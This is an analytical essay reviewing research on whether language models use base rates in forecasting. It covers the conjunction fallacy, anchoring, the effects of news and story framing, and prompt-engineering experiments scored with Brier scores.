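A forecaster needs three abilities to use a base rate well, and they are easy to confuse. The forecaster must be able to combine a given base rate with the other evidence, recall or find the base rate when nobody has provided it, and notice when a question calls for one. Seymour Fox, from Kahneman's textbook team, could recall the base rate but did not notice that his own estimate called for it.

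The lawyer-engineer and taxicab problems mainly test computation, because the base rate is given in the question alongside the competing evidence. The set-up is also familiar to anyone who has taken a statistics course. The hospital task tests recall as well, but the model doesn't have to notice that a base rate is relevant, because the prompt includes an explicit request for a starting estimate.

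Computing is probably the least of the three difficulties for current models. Vitali and Banaji themselves mention that language models have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the taxicab problem needs only a few multiplications. The improvement that Bini and colleagues found between model generations also supports this view. The failures of GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3 Opus are therefore a poor guide to how today's models would do on such problems.

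A model might get a perfect score with little reasoning, because textbooks and websites have reprinted these problems for decades, usually with the solution. Bini and colleagues used the original description of Jack almost word for word, and a model could answer 41% to the taxicab problem from memory. Changing the numbers is a simple way to test for memorization. If 5% of the cabs are Blue and the witness is right 90% of the time, the answer is 32%, and a model that still says 41% is repeating the memorized answer. Memory could also lower a score, since the same textbooks explain at length why people say 80%.

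A language model's recall of a fact can override the set-up of an experiment. Toubia and colleagues asked people how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after first mentioning a number that was too high or too low. People's estimates moved toward the number they had seen. The researchers also put the question to "digital twins", a language model instructed to answer as those people would, and 98.8% of the twins gave the correct figure of 54. An experimenter who looked only at this result might conclude that the model resists misleading numbers, when it had just recalled the correct answer.

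Recall is harder to test, because a model may be trained on a lot of text about a subject without learning how often something happens. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that models learn from skewed samples and cannot reliably correct for how the samples arose. On programming forums, for example, experts post solutions, while the many readers who don't know the answer post nothing. A model trained on these forums can learn how often posted answers are correct, but not how often nobody has an answer. News archives probably have the same flaw as a source of base rates, because journalists report coups but seldom report that a government survived the month.

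The wording of a question can skew the sample further. Scholten and colleagues imagine a country where people write twice as much about the governing party as about the opposition, with the same mix of praise and criticism for each. A voter who asks a model for the parties' advantages will get more points in favour of the governing party, and one who asks for their disadvantages will get more points against it. Neither voter learns that the ratio of praise to criticism is the same for both parties. A forecasting question that names one outcome may likewise lead a model to produce material about that outcome and omit the cases in which nothing happened.

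Scholten and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of monitoring and control, meaning that models don't check where their information comes from or correct their answers accordingly. This would explain why a model fails to notice that a base rate is missing. But their argument is theoretical, and it applies less obviously to models that write out and revise long reasoning before they answer. They suggest hidden reasoning of this kind as a partial remedy. Only an experiment can establish whether it leads a model to look for base rates without prompting.

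Such an experiment could present the same forecasting question in three ways. The question might be, for example, whether a central bank governor will leave office this year, after news of a quarrel with the government. The first prompt would state how often governors leave in a typical year, the second would instruct the model to estimate that rate before forecasting, and the third would request only the forecast. A model that does well with the first prompt but badly with the second can use the rate when given it but has trouble recalling it. A model that does badly only with the third can recall and use the rate, but doesn't do so unprompted. A reminder to look for a reference class should help this second model, but would do little for one that recalls the wrong rate.

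## Do vivid detail and stories pull model forecasts away from base rates?

They can. On unfamiliar problems, some models still rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it, and most models made worse forecasts when a prompt turned the question into a short film script. But detail from real news usually helps recent models, at least when they can search for it themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how far an irrelevant detail moves a current model's probability on a real forecasting question.

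### Why a longer story is less likely

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. In a similar experiment, people thought that a California earthquake causing a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

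Both answers are examples of the conjunction fallacy. The chance of two events together is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Adding an event to a scenario never raises its probability, because the event's chance given the rest of the scenario can't exceed one. Suppose an invasion of Poland has a 2% chance and would lead to a suspension of relations half the time, so the two together have a 1% chance. If relations would also be suspended in 1% of futures without an invasion, the total chance of a suspension is about 2%. But a forecaster who considers only the suspension may not think of Poland, and may say 0.5%. Mentioning the invasion supplies a cause, which makes the suspension easier to imagine. Part of the error may therefore come from people underestimating the simple event rather than overestimating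 the detailed one.

The gap between how likely a story sounds and how likely it is grows as the story gets longer. If a scenario has five steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 33% chance.

This applies only to details of the predicted outcome. A detail the forecaster already knows to be true, such as the manager's experience in the example of the 100 projects, is evidence and can raise or lower the probability. News articles mostly contain evidence, although much of it is weak. But when a model writes out a possible future, it adds details that may never happen.

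### Linda, Bob and Jev

The best-known conjunction problem describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They seem to judge likelihood by how well each option fits the description, which also leads people to neglect base rates.

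Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, gave nine models new problems of this kind and changed details that don't affect the logic. One problem describes Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The options are that Kai works in law enforcement, or that he works in law enforcement and takes part in cultural preservation organisations. In another version, the added detail is that he learns to play the ukulele. Like people, the models generally made the error of choosing the longer option more often when the added detail fit the description than when it was unrelated.

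Some prompts also included a solved example, the original Linda problem. When Jiang and colleagues rewrote this example to be about someone called Bob, all nine models did worse on the new problems. They call this token bias, meaning that a change of wording shifts the answers in a predictable direction although the logic stays the same. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

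In another of their tests, which is closer to forecasting, the model must assume that Taylor Swift will go on tour in 2027 and choose the more likely of two outcomes: her first show is a flop, or her first show is a flop but the tour eventually sells over a million tickets. Models did better on such problems when an unknown name such as Lauren replaced the celebrity's. A model's knowledge of Swift is good evidence about ticket sales, but it can't make the second outcome more likely than the first.

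Wording still affects newer models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability exercises. The models averaged 96% accuracy on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Disguising familiar problems lowered performance by more than 20%, and misleading suggestions in the prompt lowered it by up to 34%.

Familiar wording can also trigger the wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons they easily can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) simplified 97 puzzles in this way and found that leading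 models solved the originals but often failed the easy versions. Every model did better when the easy version also had a new setting, such as football fans who change teams, so the failures were at least partly due to memory of the originals.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each without writing any text. In autumn 2026, they gave Jev a classic conjunction problem 500 times and an edited version 500 times. It chose correctly every time on the classic problem and wrongly every time on the edited one, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers.

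Running one prompt 500 times measures a model's consistency on only one problem, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios, with different subjects, wording and languages, and ran each 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of these runs, slightly worse than guessing. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. Accuracy averaged 52% when the simpler option came first and 40% when it came second, and in two scenarios reversing the order raised accuracy from 0 to 100%.

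Jev is designed for fast decisions, so its failures may not carry over to models that reason at length. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites research in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. GPT-5's rate is still too high to rely on its probabilities being consistent.

A user who asks one question at a time would not notice the error. In an example from Jhang's experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and records every bird species he sees. It gave a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. This sounds cautious, but it would be inconsistent if the model gave only a 1% chance that he drives a long-haul truck. A forecaster can check by also asking for the probability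 of the simpler event, preferably in a separate prompt, because a model given both questions together may adjust one answer to fit the other.

### Forecasts written as fiction

A prompt can also turn the whole forecast into a story. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested this on twelve models with 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The main set had 334 questions from July to September 2024, and a hold-out set had 130 from the following months. Each model saw summaries of up to 30 news articles per question.

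In the direct prompt, Lu told the model to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates, adjust for the news and the details of the case, and weigh arguments on both sides. In the narrative prompt, Lu asked for a film script of under 150 words, set after the outcome was known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether the event happened and what probability their models had given it. Both prompts included the same news. Lu ran each prompt five times per question and calculated Brier scores from the median forecast. The table shows five of the models.

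| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Hold-out set, direct | Hold-out set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The script worsened the scores of 11 of the 12 models on the main set and 10 of the 12 on the hold-out set. DeepSeek-V3 would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

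Writing fiction clearly made the forecasts worse, but the experiment can't show that the story displaced base rates, because the prompts also differed in other ways. Only the direct prompt mentions base rates or requests arguments on both sides. The script prompt also describes the forecasters' models as never wrong, which conflicts with expressing uncertainty. The 150-word limit leaves little room for reasoning, but it is probably not the main explanation. Four of the models (o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1) reason at length before they write their answer, so the limit should have affected them less. Their scores worsened by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.043 for the six OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek models that don't.

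With the scripts, the two Claude models became underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. If vivid stories made outcomes feel certain, the scripts should have made models overconfident instead. The two models may have had trouble turning a scene into a probability, regardless of how they used the base rate.

The direct prompt led models to write about base rates, but they didn't always use them well. One question asked whether a recall of liquid egg products, issued on 30 June 2024, would close before 1 October, which it did. On 17 September, o3 wrote that 85% of similar recalls close within three months, and that three quarters close within about 80 days. It adjusted slightly for paperwork delays and the modest size of the recall, and forecast 80%. GPT-4o-mini wrote vaguely that such recalls take "a few months", focused on recent food scares and forecast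 30%.

The details of the case barely moved o3's forecast, but o3 used the wrong reference class. If the recall was still open after 79 days, as the question implies, the relevant cases are recalls that stay open that long. By o3's figures, about 25 in 100 recalls do, and about 10 of those 25 close within the three months. The base rate was therefore about 40%, not 85%. The error happened to improve the score, since the forecast of 80% scored 0.04 and 40% would have scored 0.36. o3 gave no source for its figures, so they may be invented.

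An earlier experiment with fiction had the opposite result. In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) describe tests they ran in April and May 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data then ended in September 2021. They asked the models about events of 2022, either directly or by requesting a story set in the future whose characters look back on what happened. For an awards question, the story might show a family watching the ceremony on television as the presenter reads out the winner's name. Pham and Cunningham found that GPT-4 picked Academy Award winners more accurately when it told a story.

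Refusals could explain much of the difference. DailyAI reported that ChatGPT mostly declined to guess when asked directly about the awards or the economy, but readily wrote the stories. If so, fiction helped by getting ChatGPT to answer at all. Fiction had little room to help this way in Lu's study, where the models answered the direct prompt except for nine questions about China and Taiwan that the DeepSeek models left unanswered.

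The tasks also differed. A story about an awards ceremony has to name one winner. Pham and Cunningham ran their prompts many times, so counting how often each name comes up gives a rough set of probabilities without any story having to state one. Lu's scripts had to include a probability, which is harder to fit into a scene set after the outcome is known. Lu's models also had fresh news, and the direct prompt included instructions for using it. The two results are therefore compatible, because a story can get a prediction from a model that would otherwise decline to give one and still be a poor way to estimate a probability.

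A fairer test would keep both prompts the same length, include the same instruction about base rates in each, and vary the base rate to see how far each forecast moves.

### When news changes the answer

News may contain the fact that settles a question, but it also contains rumours and excitement. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from 2025, once with up to ten short news excerpts and once with none. The questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 25 in each of six categories. The table shows the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct, averaged over the four models and for GPT-5 alone.

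| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| All six | 64% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

On average, news helped in finance and sports and hurt in entertainment and technology. GPT-5 did not lose accuracy in any category. But with 25 questions per category, one answer changes a model's accuracy by 4 points, so most of these differences are weak evidence.

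The study also reports Brier scores, but some of them don't fit the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its stated confidence were the probability of Yes, a correct answer would score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. The models were asked only for "the confidence", so they may sometimes have given their confidence in the answer they chose rather than the probability of Yes.

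Karkar and Chopra describe a case of what they call rumour overweighting. The question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered No with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. Given headlines from April and May saying that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it answered Yes with 65% confidence, but the tariffs did not exceed 150%.

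The probability of Yes had apparently risen from 15% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by about 10.5. That would be right only if such headlines were 10.5 times as likely to appear when an increase of this size follows as when it doesn't. Newspapers report many proposals that governments later drop, so the true ratio is probably much lower. If it were 2, the forecast should have risen to only 26%.

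In one example of recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest news, a model forecast whether the S&P 500 index would close above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, it put the chance at 34%, and its stated reasons were that the index was near 6,000 and few trading days were left. When the model was given excerpts about "record highs" and analysts raising their targets, its forecast rose to 54%. The index did not close above 6,050 that day.

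The answer flipped from No to Yes, but the odds rose by a factor of only 2.3, and a 54% forecast that turns out wrong isn't a serious error. The change was still probably a mistake. Traders had read the same headlines, so the index already reflected them, and the headlines should have had little effect on a forecast of its next few days.

News can even make a model misread the question. Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model without news took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly said Yes because applications had opened in March before. With excerpts about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, it took the question to be about that trade fair, dropped its suitable base rate and said No. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how common each error is.

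### When models can search for themselves

A larger study, *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that research tools helped every model. It tested twelve models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket that opened and closed between March and May 2026. The models forecast each event on at least three dates, with and without tools to search dated news, read whole articles and run calculations. The news came from an archive of 18.8 million articles, and the search tool returned only articles dated on or before the day of the forecast.

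The tools lowered the Brier score of all twelve models. This version of the score runs from 0 (best) to 2, and giving every possible outcome the same probability scored 0.771. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.698 to 0.564, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 0.805, worse than equal probabilities, to 0.655. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 0.546, with a notebook carried over from earlier dates. Every model still scored worse than the market's prices, which scored 0.498, although traders may have had information that the archive lacked.

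Scores also improved more from one forecast date to the next when more new evidence had appeared. They improved by 0.071 when there was a lot and changed by only 0.007 when there was little. If models had mostly been reacting to noise, more evidence should not have helped this much.

These results probably differ from Karkar and Chopra's for several reasons. Karkar and Chopra's models received up to ten excerpts from a search on the question's text and could not look further. Ye and colleagues' models chose their own searches and could check a headline against the full article. GPT-5.5 averaged about 70 searches, article readings and calculations per forecast. Most of Ye and colleagues' models were also newer. GPT-5 was the only model that news did not hurt in the smaller study, which suggests that stronger models handle news better.

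The choice of questions also favoured the tools, because Ye and colleagues kept an event only if a language model judged that the archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast. Searching might help less, or do harm, on questions with thin or misleading coverage.

Ye and colleagues prompted the models to "set the outside view first", before looking at the details of the case. This was meant to keep "a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating", the problem in the tariff example. But all three prompts they compared (without tools, with tools, and with tools and a notebook) included the instruction, so it can't explain why the tools helped. The study also doesn't show whether the instruction itself helped.

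The improvement may have come from base rates rather than case details, because the tools can supply both. The models could search for similar past events and use a formula from the prompt to turn the number of events into a probability. If something has happened k times in n years, the chance of at least one occurrence in the next t years is 1 − exp(−kt/n). For three events in ten years and half a year to go, this gives about 14%. An experiment could separate the effects of base rates and case details by giving one group of models only articles about past cases and another only news about the present one.

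### Numbers that should not matter

Forecasts can also move away from the base rate through anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number the forecaster has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Imperatrice and colleagues tested this by telling Jev the sum of two dice before asking for a sentence of three to nine months in a shoplifting case. The dice should have had no effect, but the average sentence was 6.25 months after a roll of 3 and 6.55 months after a roll of 9. In the experiment with legal professionals that inspired the test, the same two rolls led to sentences of 5.28 and 7.81 months, a shift about eight times as large as Jev's.

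Results for other models are mixed. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different estimates after high and low anchors. Jhang reports that in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), larger models and models trained to reason were less susceptible to anchoring. But Jhang also cites Lou and Sun, who found anchoring in stronger GPT models even when they told the models to ignore the anchor.

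Jhang's own experiment on models from 2026 shows how to measure the effect. The model estimates a quantity after seeing a number 1.5 times too high, and again after seeing one 1.5 times too low. In one version, the prompt says that the number comes from a random generator, and in another from a reliable source. The anchoring index compares the gap between the two estimates with the gap between the two anchors:

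index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. If the true value is 900, the anchors are 1,350 and 600. A model that answers 950 after the high anchor and 850 after the low one has an index of about 0.13. A model may be right to give some weight to a number from a reliable source, but it should give none to a number from a random generator.

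But these are factual questions, so a model may recall the answer, as with the number of African countries in the United Nations. A forecast has no answer to recall, so anchoring might be stronger there. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that warns models against anchoring when they answer forecasting questions, but comparing scores with and without the warning doesn't show how far an anchor moves a forecast.

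No published experiment seems to have added irrelevant numbers or vivid details to real forecasting questions and measured the effect on current models. A researcher could easily do this by taking the tariff question and adding a random percentage, a colourful account of the negotiating room, or a dull paragraph of the same length. None of these should change the probability. The researcher could also state how often governments carry out such threats, to test whether giving a model the base rate makes these additions less likely to shift its forecast.

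## Does asking for a reference class make forecasts more accurate?

Asking for a reference class may make forecasts slightly more accurate, but nobody has shown this convincingly. In the largest test, two prompts that asked for a base rate improved Brier scores by 0.016 and 0.019, and combining them with other successful prompts brought no further gain. A prompt that asked the model to start from a base rate and update it formally, one piece of evidence at a time, made forecasts clearly worse. These results come from models released in 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the test on current ones.

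### A few extra words in the prompt

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, by Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested each of 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. None of these models reasons at length before answering. The 100 yes-or-no questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and the models were given no news.

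The questions came from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that mixes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites with automatically generated ones about economic, weather and other data. One was whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and another was whether Clermont-Ferrand would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December.

The control prompt contained only the question and a request for a percentage. The other 37 prompts modified it, usually by a sentence or two. Three of them asked for reference classes:

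- **Base Rate First** asks how often similar events have happened in the past, before any details of the case, and then has the model adjust that rate for the case.
- **Frequency-Based Reasoning** asks in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.
- **Multiple Reference Classes** has the model think of several classes, estimate a probability for each and combine them, giving more weight to the more informative ones.

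The researchers analysed the results in two ways, and the table shows both for a selection of prompts. Negative numbers are improvements in the Brier score.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Change, main analysis | Change, simple test | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | 42.7% | −0.014 | −0.019 | Simple test only |
| Base Rate First | 42.8% | −0.011 | −0.016 | Simple test only |
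| Chain of Thought (explain each step) | 43.5% | −0.011 | −0.016 | No |
| Step-Back (name a general principle first) | 45.5% | −0.011 | −0.015 | Simple test only |
| Multiple Reference Classes | 44.3% | −0.004 | −0.009 | No |
| Deep Breath ("take a deep breath") | 44.7% | −0.005 | −0.009 | No |
| Bayesian Reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 | +0.025 | Both |
| Control | 45.3% | | | |

The four models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so a gain of 0.016 is about 7%. An hour of training improved human forecasters' scores by a similar amount in the tournaments described earlier. But Chain of Thought, which doesn't mention base rates, improved scores exactly as much as Base Rate First. The control prompt probably led models to answer with just a number, so some of the gain may come from writing anything relevant before answering. Multiple Reference Classes, the most elaborate of the three,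 did no better than the "take a deep breath" prompt.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Both analyses use the difference between the Brier score with the new prompt and the score with the control, calculated as new minus control for each model and question. The simple test checks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be chance. The main analysis also allows for some questions and some models having larger differences than others, whatever the prompt. If none of the 37 prompts worked, about two would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so both analyses use a stricter threshold.

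Schoenegger and colleagues explain that the effects weakened once they accounted for variation between questions and models, but their results suggest another reason. The standard error for Base Rate First is about 0.005 in both analyses, so the main analysis is no less certain. The estimates themselves shift by about 0.005 for nearly every prompt. The 37 estimates in the main analysis also add up to almost zero, which would be unlikely if they measured the distance from the control.

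The main analysis seems to compare each prompt with the average of the 37 prompts, which beat the control (a bare question) by about 0.005, rather than with the control itself. If so, the two results don't conflict, because the main analysis shows that the base-rate prompts were not clearly better than the other prompts, while the simple test shows that they beat the control.

However, the simple test probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the 390 forecasts made with Base Rate First as independent. They cover only 100 questions, and the four models are likely to be wrong about many of the same ones. If the models' differences were perfectly correlated, there would be only 100 independent observations. The gain would then be about 1.5 standard errors from zero instead of 3, and could easily be luck. The correct figure is somewhere between 1.5 and 3.

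All 37 comparisons also share a single set of control answers. If those answers were unusually poor by chance, every other prompt would look good. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), running the same forecasting system twice with different random seeds moved the forecasts by 6 percentage points on average, even though each forecast was the median of five attempts. That system used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Schoenegger and colleagues chose settings that reduce randomness, so their results were probably less noisy.

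### How much of the gain comes from lower forecasts?

Base Rate First lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%, and Frequency-Based Reasoning lowered it to 42.7%. On questions that mostly resolve No, that alone would improve the score. Suppose a prompt lowers every forecast by the same amount d. If m is the average forecast before the change and r is the Yes share, the Brier score changes by

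d² − 2d(m − r)

Schoenegger and colleagues don't report the Yes share, so the calculation needs an assumption. About half of ForecastBench's questions are automatically generated, and many of these ask whether a number will rise, which might happen half the time. The other half mostly ask whether something will happen by a deadline. If a fifth of those resolve Yes, the overall Yes share is 35%. For Base Rate First, d is 0.025 and m is 0.453, so the change is 0.025² − 2 × 0.025 × (0.453 − 0.35), or about −0.0045. The table shows the change under other assumptions.

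| Assumed Yes share | Change from lower forecasts alone | Share of Base Rate First's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −0.016 | All |
| 20% | −0.012 | Three quarters |
| 30% | −0.007 | Under half |
| 35% | −0.0045 | Just over a quarter |
| 40% | −0.002 | An eighth |

The shift would explain the whole gain only if about 12% of the questions resolved Yes, which seems too low for a set with so many questions about rising and falling numbers. For Frequency-Based Reasoning, that figure would have to be about 7%.

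Results from other prompts also suggest that lower forecasts do not fully explain the improvement. Step-Back gained 0.015 without lowering the average forecast. A self-critique prompt lowered it to 42.9%, almost as far as Base Rate First did, but gained only 0.009.

A uniform shift is a simplification too, because Base Rate First also raised the standard deviation of the forecasts from 18.5 to 20.7 percentage points. If the extra spread had been unrelated to the outcomes, it would have worsened the score by 0.207² − 0.185², or about 0.009. The score improved instead, so if the gain is real, the prompt must also have helped the models tell events that happened from events that didn't. With a 35% Yes share, that help would improve the score by about 0.020, enough to offset the effect of the extra spread and account for most of the gain.

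### Two good prompts together

If these gains were real and came from different sources, combining prompts should have produced larger gains. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues paired the best prompts and tested the pairs on the same 100 questions. They added two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini.

| Combination | Sum of the separate gains | Actual change from control |
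|---|---|---|
| Base Rate First and Chain of Thought | −0.032 | −0.007 |
| Base Rate First and Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.035 | −0.012 |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning and Chain of Thought | −0.035 | −0.016 |

No pair of prompts gained more than either prompt had gained alone, although the gains shouldn't be expected to add up fully because requests for a base rate overlap. None of these changes was significant after correction in either analysis. A longer prompt that combined base rates, lists of pros and cons, and imagined scenarios gained 0.017, which was also not significant, and it was unclear which part was responsible. Results for the two reasoning models were similar to those for the others.

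Luck in the first study probably explains part of the decline. The researchers chose these prompts because they had scored best, and the best of 37 results is usually partly due to chance. Kahneman and Tversky's advice to adjust an impressive first result toward the average applies to prompts as well as to books. Reusing the same questions should have favoured the chosen prompts, since any quirk in the questions that helped them the first time would help them again.

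Using the two base-rate prompts together lowered the average forecast to 38.4%, much further than either prompt had alone. If the control average was again about 45% and 35% of the questions resolved Yes, the lower forecasts alone would account for about 0.009 of the 0.012 gain. Repeating the request for a base rate seems to have made the models lean further toward No without making them much better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

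### When the model updates step by step

The Bayesian Reasoning prompt seems to follow the textbook method: the model is asked for a starting probability based on historical data or general knowledge, then for a new probability after each piece of specific information, in line with the odds rule. The prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.030 in the main analysis and 0.025 in the simple test. The only prompt that did worse had the model write five candidate answers and choose among them.

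The Base Rate First prompt also starts from a historical base rate but asks for only one overall adjustment, so the repeated updating probably causes the harm. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may imitate the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing the calculation properly.

Another possible cause is that the models counted related facts as separate evidence. Suppose a model starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and lists three facts that each seem twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Doubling the odds three times gives 2 to 1, or 67%. But if all three facts reflect the same development, the odds should double only once, and the correct answer is 33%. The models had no news, so they had to produce their "new information" from memory, which makes such overlaps likely.

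The forecasts fit this account. Those from the Bayesian prompt were 19.9 percentage points from 50% on average, the furthest of any prompt, compared with 13.4 points for the control. Their standard deviation was 25 points, up from 18.5. If this extra spread had been unrelated to the outcomes, it would have added about 0.028 to the Brier score. The simple test found a slightly smaller loss, which suggests that little of the extra spread was related to the outcomes.

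Chain of Thought also moved forecasts away from 50%, by 17.2 points on average, and it improved the score, so more decisive forecasts aren't necessarily worse. Applying probability theory correctly, with correct inputs, can't make forecasts less accurate on average, but a model told to "use Bayes' rule" may get the inputs wrong.

### Base rates as a late check

Many forecasting researchers use a scratchpad prompt, which has the model write notes in a fixed order before it gives a probability. *ForecastBench* compares such a prompt with a "zero-shot" one, which asks for the answer directly. Schoenegger and colleagues included a prompt of the scratchpad type in their second study, and its steps show where the base rate comes in:

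1. Rephrase and expand the question.
2. Give reasons why the answer might be No and rate their strength.
3. Do the same for Yes.
4. Weigh the reasons as a superforecaster would.
5. State a first probability.
6. Check whether it is too confident or not confident enough, and consider anything missed, such as the base rate.
7. State the final probability.

This prompt reverses the order Tetlock recommends. The model reasons from the details of the case first and considers the base rate only after it has given a number, which may then act as an anchor. Compared with the control, the prompt improved the Brier score by only 0.004. A long prompt that told the model to act as a superforecaster, start with reference classes and avoid adjusting too far improved it by 0.010. Tetlock would predict a larger improvement from the long prompt, but neither improvement was significant, and the difference between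 them is small enough to be chance.

ForecastBench also supplied a prompt written by superforecasters. The model rephrases the question as a statement, gives odds that it is true, thinks of two or three other statements that would change those odds, and settles on a final answer. It never has to look for a reference class. This was the only prompt in the second study that did significantly worse in the main analysis, by 0.023, or 0.016 compared with the control. Forecasts made with it averaged 50%. On the same assumptions as before, the higher forecasts alone would account for about 0.012, most of the loss. Advice that works for skilled people may not work as instructions for a model, even when they write the instructions themselves.

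### Letting a program write the prompts

Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, built a program to search for better forecasting prompts, described in *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (Wilson, 2025). A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped write the first 25 prompts. The program tested them on 112 open questions, then had Gemini alter and combine the five best to make 25 more. It stopped after 100 prompts, and the best ones went through a final test on 230 other questions. All the forecasting models were given recent news.

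The standard prompt, used as the control, doesn't mention base rates. It has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. It also includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is a rough outside view that applies one base rate to all kinds of events. It can mislead the model when change is normal, as with the recall of egg products.

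Wilson scored the prompts before the questions had resolved, by treating the forecast of the Metaculus community as the true probability. If the community's probability is c and the model's is p, the score is

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and the best possible score on the 230 questions was 38.8. The table shows the results with 90% margins of error.

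| Model | Standard prompt | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

The weakest model improved the most, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, did not improve. The prompts that worked for GPT-4.1 also helped two other OpenAI models but not Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. According to Wilson, the best of these prompts rely heavily on red and blue teaming, in which the model argues for and against a forecast. Wilson also noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names tended to do worse than the standard prompt, but warns that this came from a quick look.

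The scoring method rewards agreement with the community's forecast, so it can penalise a model for using a better base rate. If the community says 20% and a careful look at past cases supports 5%, a model scores about 8 for forecasting 5% and about 28 for repeating the community's 20%.

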